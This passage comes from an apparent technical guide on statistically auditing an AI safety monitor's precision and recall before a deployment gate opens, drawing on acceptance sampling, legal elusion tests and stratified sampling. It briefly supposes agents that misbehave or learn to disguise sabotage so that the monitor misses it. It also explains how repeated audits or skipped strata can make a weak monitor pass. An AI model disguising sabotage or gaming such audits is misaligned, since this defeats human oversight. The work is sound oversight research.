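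On average, the example monitor needs 92 flags under this plan instead of 112, and a monitor at the threshold needs 79. However, the audit sometimes takes 120 flags and a second round of review, so the developer has to keep reviewers available. *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that double sampling can be impractical when each inspection takes a long time. The delay is small if reviewing a flag takes minutes, but investigating a long agent run could take days.

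The military standard allows up to seven successive samples. Wald's sequential test takes this further by allowing a decision after every single item.

### Failed audits and repeat attempts

Double sampling allows a second sample without exceeding the 5% limit, because the calculation includes both samples. A developer that draws a fresh sample after a failed audit, and counts only that one, gives the monitor another 5% chance of passing each time.

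Suppose a monitor has exactly 80% precision, and the developer repeats the 112-flag audit until the monitor passes:

| Audits allowed | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 13.4% |
| 5 | 21.3% |
| 12 | 43.7% |

With a new attempt every month, nearly half of such monitors would pass the gate within a year, even though every audit followed the rules. Repeated attempts help monitors far below the threshold much less. At 75% precision, the chance of passing at least once in 12 attempts is 2.3%.

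Banning second attempts would block some good monitors, because the example monitor fails about one audit in eleven by chance. The developer can instead decide in advance how many attempts to allow and divide the 5% false-pass limit among them. With three attempts, each could have a limit of 1.67%. By the normal approximation, each audit would then need about 150 flags for the example monitor to pass it 90% of the time.

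The US military specification *MIL-DTL-642E* allows a contractor to correct a rejected lot, or remove the defective units, and submit it again. The contractor must keep the resubmitted lot separate from new lots and disclose the earlier rejection, and the lot gets tightened inspection. A deployment gate could easily adopt the disclosure rule. If a monitor passed on its fourth attempt, the report would have to include the three earlier failures, which substantially change what the pass means.

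### Switching rules and changed monitors

The standards also adjust how strict inspection is over a continuing series of lots. Under MIL-STD-105E, inspectors switch to tightened inspection after rejecting two of five or fewer consecutive lots, and return to normal after accepting five in a row. They may use smaller samples if ten consecutive lots pass, the samples contain few defects, and production is steady. After rejecting a total of five lots under tightened inspection, they stop accepting lots by sampling until the producer corrects the problem. The 2026 ISO edition also lets inspectors skip some lots from producers with a good record.

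These rules make the AQL tables more protective than a single plan suggests. A producer that keeps sending lots with 5% defects will soon face tightened inspection, and in the example above each lot's chance of passing then falls from 28% to 9%. ISO describes the aim as "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to keep its average quality at or above the agreed limit. But this pressure works over many lots. If a developer uses a gate to decide once whether to deploy an agent more widely, a false pass may cause harm before a later audit can lead to tighter rules.

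For repeated audits, switching rules are a reasonable way to reduce the sample size after a monitor has built up a good record, provided the monitor hasn't changed. ISO intends its standard for products from one producer using one production process, and requires users to treat different processes separately. A new version of the monitor's underlying model, a rewritten prompt or a different flagging threshold amounts to a new process, so the old monitor's record doesn't justify a smaller sample for the new one.

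A change in the agent can matter just as much. Suppose the developer releases an improved agent that misbehaves half as often, while the monitor's recall and false-flag rate stay the same. In a month with 1,000 real cases instead of 2,000, the monitor correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags about 200 harmless transcripts. Its precision drops from 90% to 82%, and its chance of passing the 112-flag audit from 91% to about 11%. Its earlier passes no longer reflect its current precision, so a developer should restart the audit record after a significant change to either system.

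### Deming's objection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought acceptance sampling was usually a mistake. Baudin (2017) recounts that Deming denounced it in *Out of the Crisis* as a waste of money that guarantees some customers will get defective products. Deming proposed comparing the defect rate with a break-even point, the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting one defective item through. He recommended inspecting every item if the defect rate is above that point and none if it is below.

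Suppose it costs $20 to review a flag and $500 to act on a wrong one. Reviewing then saves money only if more than 4% of flags are wrong. If 10% are wrong, reviewers should read every flag, not just a sample, before anyone acts on it. If only 2% are wrong, reviewing even a sample would cost more than it saved.

The argument depends on the process being stable, meaning that every flag has the same known chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The number of wrong flags in a sample then gives no information about the flags outside it. A sample with 20 wrong flags out of 112 would still leave an expected 10% wrong among the other 1,888, so rejecting the month's flags because of that sample would be a reaction to chance.

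But the developer at a deployment gate doesn't know the chance that a flag is wrong. The audit is meant to estimate or test that chance, and the sample is informative because the same unknown precision applies to both the sampled flags and the rest. Even Deming's rule needs a measured defect rate to compare with the break-even point.

Stability is also hard to achieve. The engineer Emmanuel Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection had saved money where Deming's rule recommended it. But in several cases, even after a long time, the factory had not brought the process under enough control to stop inspecting. Developers that often update their agents and monitors will probably have the same difficulty.

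Deming's objection applies more strongly to routine monthly audits after deployment. If reviewers already read every flag, their verdicts give the month's precision without an extra sample. If they don't, and a long record shows that precision is stable, a monthly decision to accept or reject the flags adds little. A periodic sample can still be worthwhile for detecting change.

### Sorting districts by vaccination coverage

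Public health workers use the same method under the name lot quality assurance sampling. The lot is a district or a clinic's catchment area, and the defect may be a child who has not had a vaccine. The World Health Organization recommended the method for immunisation surveys in a 1996 guide. The method suits programmes that need to know which districts need help but lack the resources for a precise estimate for each one.

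Suppose health workers check 19 randomly chosen children in each district and pass the district if at least 13 are vaccinated. A district with 80% coverage passes 93% of the time, and one with 50% coverage passes 8% of the time. This rule is good enough for deciding where to send extra staff. But a district with 70% coverage passes 67% of the time, so a pass doesn't show that coverage has reached 80%. A sample of 19 could show that with 95% confidence only if all 19 children were vaccinated.

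## Estimating recall from unflagged traffic

In the example, the recall audit has to show that the monitor missed fewer than 450 real cases, or fewer than one in 2,218 unflagged transcripts. This limit assumes that 1,800 flags were correct. For now, we treat that number as known, as if reviewers had read every flag.

The audit then works like an audit of precision, with *n* unflagged transcripts in the sample and at most *c* missed cases allowed. The sample has to be much larger than a sample of flags because almost all unflagged transcripts are harmless.

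### A sample with no missed cases

The smallest possible audit allows no misses at all. If the monitor missed exactly 450 cases, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is about (1 − 450/998,000)^*n*. The gate allows a false pass 5% of the time, so

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000451) ≈ 6,640.

The rule of three gives nearly the same answer: three times 2,218 is 6,654.

The example monitor, which missed 200 cases, would usually fail this audit. A sample of 6,640 contains 1.33 of those missed cases on average, and contains none only 26% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, a monitor with 1,800 correct flags could miss no more than about 16 cases, a recall of at least 99.1%.

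### Allowing some misses

When missed cases are this rare, the number in the sample closely follows the Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number, then

P(at most *c* misses) = e^(−λ) Σ λ^*k* / *k*!, summing over *k* from 0 to *c*.

For each *c*, the auditor finds the λ that makes this probability 5% and multiplies it by 2,218 to get the sample size. With *c* = 12, λ is 19.44 and the sample is about 43,100 transcripts. The example monitor missed 200 cases instead of 450, so its expected number of misses in a sample of that size is 200/450 of λ, or 8.64. It stays within the limit of 12 in 90% of samples.

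| Misses allowed (*c*) | Unflagged transcripts to check | Expected misses at 90% recall | Passes at 90% recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6,600 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 1 | 10,500 | 2.1 | 38% |
| 3 | 17,200 | 3.4 | 55% |
| 5 | 23,300 | 4.7 | 67% |
| 8 | 32,000 | 6.4 | 80% |
| 12 | 43,100 | 8.6 | 90% |
| 16 | 53,900 | 10.8 | 95% |

The same monitor has a 90% chance of passing the precision audit with 112 flags, so the recall audit, at 43,100 transcripts, is about 385 times as large. Pistillo and colleagues report a rate of about 50 transcripts a week for Anthropic. At that rate, reading the transcripts for the recall audit would take more than 16 years.

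Nearly all of that reading only confirms that harmless transcripts are harmless. The decision depends on whether the sample contains about 9 missed cases or about 19, so reviewers' false alarms can easily change it. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless transcript in 2,000 as harmful, they would add more than 20 apparent misses, and almost any monitor would fail.

### How many of the flags are real

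If the auditor reads only some of the flags, the figure of 1,800 correct flags is an estimate, so the limit of 450 misses is uncertain too. One safe approach is to use only the lower bound from the precision audit. If the monitor passes that audit, its precision is above 80%, so more than 1,600 flags are correct. Recall is then above 80% if the monitor missed fewer than 400 cases, so the recall audit can test for 400 misses instead of 450.

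Each audit can use the full permitted 5% error. If recall is 80% or lower, either at most 1,600 flags are correct or the monitor missed at least 400 cases. In the first case, the monitor passes the precision audit at most 5% of the time, and in the second, it passes the recall audit at most 5% of the time. The gate opens only if the monitor passes both audits, so in either case it wrongly opens at most 5% of the time.

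This approach needs a large sample, though. For the example monitor to pass nine times in ten, the recall audit would need about 63,600 unflagged transcripts and would allow up to 17 misses. Reading all 2,000 flags and 43,100 unflagged transcripts gives the same protection with 45,100 reviews. It also removes sampling error from the month's precision figure, so the example monitor could fail only the recall audit by chance. The developer can then plan that audit for a 90% pass rate instead of 95%, which reduces the sample by another 10,800 transcripts.

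### One interval from two samples

A cheaper approximate method combines results from a sample of flags and a sample of unflagged transcripts. Shang, Langlois and colleagues developed it for Yahoo Mail in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (2023). Yahoo Mail's classifiers sorted incoming email into categories such as travel, finance and invoices. Many categories made up less than 5% of the mail, and some less than 1%. The company wanted to check each classifier every few weeks and estimate both precision and recall to within 5 percentage points. Human editors had to label every email used in a check.

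Their illustrative example is a random sample of 5,000 emails:

| | In the category | Not in the category |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier says yes | 138 | 22 |
| Classifier says no | 108 | 4,732 |

Precision is 86.3%, with a margin of 5.3 points, and recall is 56.1%, with a margin of 6.2 points. Both margins are too wide even after 5,000 labels, because only 160 emails count toward precision and only 246 toward recall.

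Shang and colleagues therefore sample the two rows separately and take a larger share of the emails that the classifier selected. In the monitor's terms, the auditor checks *n*₁ flags and *n*₀ unflagged transcripts. Let *p*₁ be the share of flags that are real cases, *p*₀ the share of unflagged transcripts that are real cases, and *k* the number of flags divided by the number of unflagged transcripts in the whole month. Then

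recall = 1 / (1 + *p*₀ / (*k* *p*₁)).

Recall is now a function of two proportions from independent samples, and it depends on them only through their ratio. The logarithm of the estimated ratio, ln(p̂₀/p̂₁), is roughly normal in large samples, with variance

V = (1 − p̂₁)/(*n*₁p̂₁) + (1 − p̂₀)/(*n*₀p̂₀).

Adding *z*√V to the logarithm gives an upper bound on the ratio, and putting that bound into the recall formula gives a lower bound on recall:

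L = 1 / (1 + (p̂₀ / (*k* p̂₁)) e^(*z*√V)).

If the auditor finds 180 real cases in 200 flags and 9 missed cases in 43,100 unflagged transcripts, estimated recall is 89.6% and its one-sided 95% lower bound (*z* = 1.645) is 83.3%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 9 missed cases. The flags contribute only 0.5% of V, so checking more of them would hardly raise the bound.

### The best ratio of flags to unflagged transcripts

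For a fixed total number of reviews, some division between flags and unflagged transcripts makes V as small as possible. Shang and colleagues prove which one it is. Write Ω₁ = *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) and Ω₀ = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) for the odds that a flagged or an unflagged transcript is a real case. The variance becomes

V = 1/(*n*₁Ω₁) + 1/(*n*₀Ω₀).

Moving one review from one group to the other stops helping when both terms change at the same rate, that is, when 1/(*n*₁²Ω₁) = 1/(*n*₀²Ω₀). Rearranging gives the theorem:

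*n*₁/*n*₀ = √(Ω₀/Ω₁).

For the example monitor, Ω₁ is 9 and Ω₀ is about 0.0002, so the best ratio is one flag per 212 unflagged transcripts. An auditor who reads 43,100 unflagged transcripts should also read about 200 flags, which is more than the precision audit needs.

Shang and colleagues considered a mail classifier with 86% precision and 56% recall, close to the figures in the 5,000-email example. They calculated that a sample of 265 selected and 4,340 unselected emails, 4,605 in total, would bring the margins of error for both precision and recall within 5 percentage points. Simple random sampling would take about 7,700 emails. For another classifier, which selected nearly a third of all mail, 447 emails were enough.

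The theorem requires a guess at precision and recall before the audit, but a bad guess may do little harm. Shang and colleagues found that taking more flags than the best ratio widens the recall interval only slowly. The extra flags also narrow the precision interval. The theorem minimises only the variance for recall, so a developer with a strict precision gate may need extra flags anyway.

### When the sample contains few misses

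Shang and colleagues say the normal approximation requires at least 5 or 10 items in each of the table's four cells. In their tests on simulated data with 5,000 or 10,000 items, the interval contained the true recall between 93.6% and 96.1% of the time. But even their rarest categories had about 10 expected misses per sample.

In the invented month, a sample of 5,000 unflagged transcripts contains one missed case on average. There is a 37% chance that it contains none, and the formula is then undefined because it takes the logarithm of zero. The auditor needs about 25,000 transcripts to expect five missed cases and about 50,000 to expect ten.

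Shang and colleagues plan sample sizes with a simpler formula that puts the same margin on each side of the estimated recall. Its lower bound is too high for a gate. If a sample of 5,000 transcripts contains one missed case and all 1,800 correct flags are known, the symmetric formula gives a lower bound of 75%, while the exact Poisson calculation gives 65.5%. With 12 misses in 43,100 transcripts, the symmetric bound is 81.1% and the exact bound is 80.0%. The logarithmic version gives 80.1% in this second case, much closer to the exact bound.

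*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) documents the same weakness on a larger scale in information retrieval. It compares nine kinds of two-sided 95% interval, including the symmetric normal interval that organisers of a legal search competition had used. In simulations that imitated large legal searches, the normal interval contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. Like the Wald interval, it shrinks to a single point, 100% recall, if the sample contains no misses. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search tool on the point estimate alone have an incentive to check fewer documents, because doing so can improve the tool's apparent recall.

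Webber recommends a Bayesian interval instead. The method starts from a weak assumption about how many relevant documents each group contains and updates it with the sample results. It then draws 40,000 plausible pairs of totals, calculates recall for each pair, and drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. Average coverage was 95% in all three sets of simulations. This interval would suit a monthly report on a monitor, but the exact counts in the sampling plan are safer for a gate, because Webber tested only two-sided intervals and notes that guaranteed coverage requires an exact method.

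### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have had to prove recall for longer than AI developers have. In a lawsuit, each side must search its files for documents relevant to the case and hand them over. Software now does much of the sorting, and the other side may demand evidence that the software hasn't missed too many relevant documents.

The usual evidence is an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the rejected documents, known as the null set. Elusion is the share of the null set that is relevant, so it corresponds to prevalence among unflagged transcripts. Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent dispute in which a court-appointed special master worked out an order with the parties that required one side to redo part of its search and run an elusion test. The null set included documents that human reviewers had rejected, as well as those that the search terms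 had missed. Likewise, if a later filter discards some of a monitor's flags and the developer claims recall for the whole pipeline, the auditor should include the discarded flags in the population to be sampled.

Recall can be poor even when the elusion rate, the share of unselected documents that are relevant, is low. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn lawyers against reading 3% elusion as 97% recall, because the two figures have different denominators. In their example, a search selects 100,000 of 1,000,000 documents. Of the selected documents, 55,000 are relevant, as are 45,000 of the other 900,000. The elusion rate is 5%, but the search found only 55% of the relevant documents.

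The gap is much wider for a safety monitor. If the monitor in the example had missed 1,800 cases instead of 200, its recall would be 50%. Elusion would be only 0.18%, so a developer could truthfully report that 99.8% of unflagged transcripts were harmless.

Margins of error cause similar confusion. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) criticises protocols that only call for a sample with a 2% margin of error, which takes about 2,400 documents. In the invented month's unflagged traffic, a margin of 2 percentage points is about 20,000 transcripts, ten times the number of real cases in the whole month. Grossman and Cormack conclude that sampling cannot give a reasonable estimate of very small percentages. That is too pessimistic for a developer who can do 43,100 reviews, but it is a fair warning about samples of a few thousand.

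Ahmadia and colleagues show how uncertain a recall estimate can be. A collection of 500,000 documents contains an estimated 10,000 relevant ones, and reviewers find 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 from the null set. Estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 10,000 total as known when that figure also came from a sample.

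Some lawyers try to save work by accepting a search if the elusion sample contains no relevant documents. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* analyzes this "accept-on-zero" test when a search with 70% recall has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The required sample size is about 12 divided by prevalence, but a search needs recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail. The corresponding figure for the monitor gate's zero-miss sample is 94.5%.

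Dimm also objects that judging a single borderline document irrelevant can turn a failure into a pass. Reviewers who read only rejected documents, nearly all of them irrelevant, may start to dismiss the few relevant ones. Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing the samples of selected and rejected documents without telling reviewers which are which. A monitor auditor can do this easily, but at the best ratio for estimating recall, the mixture would still contain only one flagged transcript for every 212 unflagged ones.

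### Choosing a cutoff with guaranteed recall

Another method starts with a random sample of all real cases in the traffic, flagged or not. If recall is 80%, each sampled case has an 80% chance of having been flagged, so the number flagged follows the same binomial distribution as the number of correct flags in a precision audit.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) uses this to decide when a legal review can stop. Before the review begins, the team labels a random sample that contains *r* relevant documents and sets them aside. Reviewers then work through the collection, with software suggesting what to read next, and stop once they have found *j* of the *r* documents. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, they must find 14 of 14, 45 of 50 or 92 of 106, the same combinations as in the precision plans.

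A simpler rule is to stop once the review has found the target share of the relevant documents in the sample, but average recall then falls short of the target. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, every document in a large collection is relevant and the target is 50%. If the sample contains 10 documents and the review stops when it finds the fifth, average recall is 45.5%. Review teams also often run an elusion test, feed the sample back into the software if the review fails, and test again later. Repeated testing makes them more likely to stop when a lucky sample exaggerates their recall.

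The rule of Lewis and colleagues also works on a classifier's ranking, so a developer could use it to choose how suspicious a transcript must look before the monitor flags it. Suppose a random sample of the month's traffic contains 50 real cases. The developer ranks all transcripts by the monitor's suspicion score and lowers the cutoff until the monitor flags 45 of the 50. The developer can then be 95% confident that the monitor's recall on that month's traffic is at least 80%. The same sample can both set the cutoff and serve as evidence because the rule fixes the number 45 in advance and the confidence calculation accounts for the choice of cutoff. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer retrains the monitor on those 50 cases.

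A larger sample of real cases lets the review stop closer to the target. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews for nine categories in a large text collection, drawing 100 random samples of each size. In one category, the maximum review effort was 14 times as high with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30. But in a category with a prevalence of 0.24%, the smallest sample required the least total effort, because reviewers had to read an average of 410 irrelevant documents to find each relevant one. The invented month has an even lower prevalence, so finding real cases at random would be a large part of the work there too.

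### Sample size and prevalence

A recall audit needs a certain number of real cases, so its size is almost inversely proportional to prevalence. The table below shows how many transcripts to check for the 80% gate at different prevalences. It assumes a monitor with 90% precision and recall and a very large body of traffic. The two middle columns count unflagged transcripts and treat the number of correct flags as known. The last column is for an auditor who samples all traffic at random until the sample contains 112 real cases, and who passes the monitor if the monitor missed at most 15 of them.

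| Prevalence | No misses allowed (passes 26% of the time) | Up to 12 misses (passes 90%) | Random sample of all traffic (passes 91%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 120 | 770 | 1,120 |
| 1% | 1,300 | 8,600 | 11,200 |
| 0.2% | 6,600 | 43,000 | 56,000 |
| 0.05% | 27,000 | 170,000 | 220,000 |
| 0.01% | 130,000 | 860,000 | 1,100,000 |

Sampling all traffic takes more work because the auditor has to find again the cases the monitor already caught. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points takes even more work than testing it against a threshold. Dimm estimates that this requires about 400 real cases, or 200,000 transcripts at the example's prevalence. Lawyers often cite 385 documents for the same purpose, but Ahmadia and colleagues remind them that this figure counts only the relevant documents in the sample.

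Recall is harder to prove for safer agents. If the developer releases an agent that misbehaves half as often, and the monitor still catches 90% of real cases, the sample needed to support the same claim doubles to about 86,000 unflagged transcripts.

At the lowest prevalences, the size of the month's traffic also matters. Suppose a month of 1,000,000 transcripts contains 100 real cases and the monitor catches 90 of them. To support a claim about that month alone, the auditor would have to read about half of the unflagged traffic, instead of the 860,000 transcripts in the table, and could allow up to 7 misses.

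A developer could spread the work over a year by reviewing 3,600 unflagged transcripts a month to reach the 43,000 required for the example monitor. But the result would describe the year's average recall, and only if neither the monitor nor the agents had changed much. The developer could instead use the monitor's own scores to concentrate the sample where missed cases are most likely, or plant known cases in the traffic rather than search for natural ones.

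## Stratified audits by monitor score and flag type

A stratified audit divides the traffic into parts, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Developers can divide the unflagged transcripts by the monitor's suspicion score, which lets them concentrate reviews where missed cases are common and support the same recall claim with fewer labels. They can also divide the flags by type to make a separate claim about each kind of behaviour, but this takes more labels, often many more.

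In the invented month, suppose the monitor scores every transcript and flags those above a threshold. Of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts, 10,000 scored just below the threshold. This near-threshold stratum contains 180 missed cases, a prevalence of 1.8%. The other 988,000 form the low-scoring stratum, which contains only 20 missed cases, or one in 49,400.

### Weighting and dividing the reviews

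Let stratum *h* contain *N*ₕ transcripts, and suppose reviewers find *x*ₕ missed cases among the *n*ₕ they read. The estimated number of missed cases in all the strata together is

M̂ = Σ *N*ₕ *x*ₕ / *n*ₕ.

Each missed case in the sample stands for *N*ₕ/*n*ₕ cases in its stratum. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, because people judge every sampled transcript and the weights undo the unequal sampling. Poor scores only make it less precise. If *p*ₕ is the true share of missed cases in a stratum, the variance is approximately

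V = Σ *N*ₕ² (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ.

The factor (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) is the finite-population correction. For a fixed total of *n* reviews, and ignoring this factor, the variance is smallest when

*n*ₕ = *n* *N*ₕσₕ / Σ *N*ₖσₖ, where σₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. When cases are rare, *N*ₕσₕ is roughly the square root of the number of transcripts times the number of missed cases. A very large stratum can therefore need most of the reviews even if it contains few of the cases. Here is how different divisions perform in the example:

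| Reviews near the threshold | Reviews of low-scoring transcripts | Variance, compared with a simple random sample |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (proportional) | 99% | 98% |
| 23% (Neyman) | 77% | 17% |
| 50% (equal) | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |

Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size barely improves precision. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) shows that proportional allocation reduces the variance of an estimated share by Σ *W*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)²/*n*, where *W*ₕ is the stratum's share of the traffic, *p*ₕ is the share being estimated within that stratum, and *p* is the same share overall. This sum is tiny here because *p*ₕ differs by less than 2 percentage points between the two strata, and one stratum holds 99% of the transcripts. Putting 90% of the reviews near the threshold, where 90% of the missed cases are, does not improve precision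 either.

When the strata are large, proportional allocation is never worse than simple random sampling, whereas equal allocation can be. Kumar and Raj tested both for estimating a classifier's accuracy, with 3,000 repetitions per experiment. On a test set of about 700,000 texts, reaching an average error of 1 percentage point took 284 labels with simple random sampling, 218 with proportional allocation and 118 with equal allocation. But on another dataset, equal allocation increased the variance under six of the seven ways of forming strata.

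Neyman allocation depends on the prevalence in each stratum, which the auditor doesn't know. Auditors usually run a pilot, in which reviewers label a few transcripts from each stratum, and use the results to divide the remaining reviews. Kumar and Raj found that the size of a single pilot is hard to choose, because a small one gives bad estimates and a large one uses up the labels it was meant to save. Updating the allocation after every small batch lowered the variance by a further 5% to 18%.

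### Savings on content moderation and interview notes

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated content moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that platforms should report precision and recall instead. They also tested how efficiently a platform could estimate recall, using a ten-keyword filter on CivilComments, a collection of 1.7 million news comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but its recall was only 33%.

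Wei and colleagues then hid the labels and counted how many they had to reveal to estimate the share of toxic comments among those the filter let through, which was 4.1%, to within a fifth of its value. That precision would place recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. Simple random sampling needed 2,247 labels. Stratified sampling needed about 940 when RoBERTa, a language model trained on separate comments, sorted the comments into eight bins by predicted toxicity. Ideal bins and allocation would have needed only 353, but finding them requires knowing all the labels. In general, the best practical choices saved about half the labels, and the worst saved none.

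Wei and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of comments, rather than equal ranges of scores, and a pilot in each bin. They used 50 pilot labels per bin, plus one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one, so that a bin with no toxic comments in its pilot would still get some of the remaining labels. They warn against too many bins because every bin needs its own pilot. (Their published variance formula squares the finite-population factor, which is a mistake, though it hardly matters for small samples.)

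This advice needs to change for a safety monitor, because real cases are about 200 times rarer in its unflagged traffic. If the developer made eight equal bins, the top one would hold 124,750 transcripts and mix the near-threshold ones with more than ten times as many low-scoring ones. Assuming the 20 low-scoring misses are spread evenly, the best allocation would reduce the variance by a factor of 2.6, compared with 6 for the narrow band of 10,000. A pilot of 50 would almost never find a missed case in the low-scoring stratum. With the two imaginary labels, the stratum's estimated prevalence would be 1 in 52, nearly a thousand times too high, and the auditor would assign about 99% of the remaining reviews to it. It is better to base the allocation on last month's audit, which also lets the auditor fix the sample sizes in advance.

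The source of the scores matters too. RoBERTa detected toxicity much better than the keyword filter it helped to audit. A monitor's own scores are less useful because a case it missed entirely will have a low score. A second AI model with different weaknesses could find more of those cases. That model doesn't need to suit the traffic perfectly. When Wei and colleagues applied a model trained on one Reddit forum to six others, stratifying still reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%.

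Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*. At the Reserve Bank of Australia, they use a language model to find paragraphs about topics such as wages in notes from interviews with firms. The model would mark only 7% of paragraphs as about wages, so a random sample of 600 would contain about 42 marked paragraphs. They compared such a sample with one that took 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, in a simulation with 400,000 paragraphs and 1,000 repetitions.

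The reported variance of estimated recall fell from 0.034 to 0.014. These figures appear to be standard deviations, because the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 0.034 for a recall of 95% measured on about 40 real cases. If so, random sampling would have needed about six times as many labels to estimate recall equally well. The reported figure for precision fell much less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

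### Why low-scoring transcripts determine the cost

Reviewers have read all 2,000 flags and found 1,800 real cases, so to satisfy the gate, the auditor must show that the monitor missed fewer than 450. Suppose reviewers also read all 10,000 near-threshold transcripts and find the 180 missed cases there. The auditor must still show that the low-scoring stratum contains fewer than 270 missed cases, or fewer than one in 3,659 transcripts.

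A plan that allows no misses in the low-scoring sample requires about 11,000 transcripts, and the example monitor passes 80% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the sample to about 17,400 transcripts and the monitor's chance of passing to 95%. The second plan requires 27,400 unflagged transcripts in total, compared with 43,100 for a simple random sample.

Most of this work is in the low-scoring stratum, which contains only a tenth of the missed cases. Better scores would not remove this work, because even if the stratum contained no missed cases, reviewers would have to read 11,000 of its transcripts to show that it had fewer than 270.

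An auditor who skips the low-scoring transcripts assumes that the monitor's low scores are right, which is a large part of what a recall audit is supposed to test. An auditor who read only the near-threshold stratum would find 180 missed cases and report a recall of 90.9%. If the low-scoring stratum contained 300 missed cases instead of 20, perhaps because agents had learned to disguise one kind of sabotage, actual recall would be 78.9%, but the auditor would still report 90.9%.

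The social media company Pinterest handles this problem by giving every item some chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's daily estimate of how many views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from a separate model, plus a small constant so that low-scoring items can still be selected. To correct for the unequal chances, Pinterest divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by that item's chance of selection. This works like stratified sampling with very many strata.

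Over a year of production, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. But when violations are very rare, the daily intervals are still wide, and a few heavily weighted items can dominate the estimate. A monitor audit has the same weakness. If reviewers check 18,000 low-scoring transcripts, each missed case they find adds 55 to the estimated total.

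### One valid bound from sparse strata

With Neyman allocation, about 7,200 reviews would have the same variance as 43,100 random ones, but too few of them would be of low-scoring transcripts to justify opening the gate. About 5,500 would be low-scoring, and a sample of that size contains no missed cases 89% of the time. The normal formula would then estimate zero variance for a stratum of 988,000 transcripts. But by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit for that stratum alone is more than 500 missed cases, which exceeds what the gate allows.

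A simple valid method is to calculate an exact upper bound for each stratum and add them. With two strata, the auditor can use 97.5% bounds. Each is too low at most 2.5% of the time, so their sum is too low at most 5% of the time. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 near-threshold transcripts and find 36 missed cases, then check 18,000 low-scoring ones and find none. The bounds are about 241 and 203 missed cases, and their sum of 444 is just low enough to pass the gate. One missed case in the low-scoring sample would raise the sum to about 547. With these sample sizes, the example monitor would pass only about 40% of the time.

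Adding bounds is wasteful because it prepares for bad luck in both samples at once. A better plan sets joint limits in advance and checks them against every possible way of dividing 450 missed cases between the strata. Suppose the monitor passes if the 2,000 near-threshold transcripts contain at most 45 missed cases and the 18,000 low-scoring ones contain at most one. A monitor that missed exactly 450 would pass this often:

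| Missed near the threshold | Missed among low-scoring transcripts | Chance of a false pass |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 150 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 200 | 2.8% |
| 210 | 240 | 4.8% |
| 180 | 270 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 350 | 1.2% |
| 0 | 450 | 0.2% |

The worst division of missed cases between strata is close to the third row, so the false pass rate stays within 5% for any division. The example monitor passes 91% of the time. This plan needs 20,000 unflagged transcripts, of which 18,000 are low-scoring. The unstratified plan needs 43,100. Stratified election audits also guard against the worst division of errors between strata.

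The calculation is simple when the samples contain no missed cases. If missed cases are rare, the worst possibility is that they are all in the stratum with the lowest sampling fraction *f*, and the 95% upper limit for the total is about 3/*f*. Reviewers who check 1.8% of the low-scoring transcripts and 20% of the near-threshold ones, and find nothing, can put the limit at about 164 missed cases. Reading the rest of the near-threshold stratum would not lower this limit. Adding separate bounds for ten strata sampled at the same rate would give a limit almost 18 times as high as this method does.

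Several published methods give shorter intervals but don't offer the same guarantee. *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (Jaworski and Zieliński, 2019) considers a buyer who has two suppliers and wants to bound the overall share of defective items. The method averages over all pairs of defect rates that give the same overall rate. Coverage can therefore be too low for a particular pair, and a gate has to hold for whichever pair is true. The final version of the method also uses a random number to calculate the interval, so a developer could draw again after an unfavourable result.

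*MOVER confidence intervals for a difference or ratio effect parameter* (2021) combines Wilson intervals from separate strata. When a sample contains no cases, the one-sided Wilson upper limit is slightly too low, at about 2.71/*n* compared with 3.00/*n* for the exact bound. A stratum with a prevalence of 2.71/*n* produces such a sample 6.7% of the time.

Webber's recommended Bayesian method can also be extended to strata by simulating the number of missed cases in each one and adding the results. The starting assumption, or prior, can then matter more than the data. Suppose reviewers find no missed cases in 20,000 reviews divided equally among eight equal strata. Webber's prior adds half an imaginary missed case to each stratum, and together these additions imply about 195 missed cases across all traffic.

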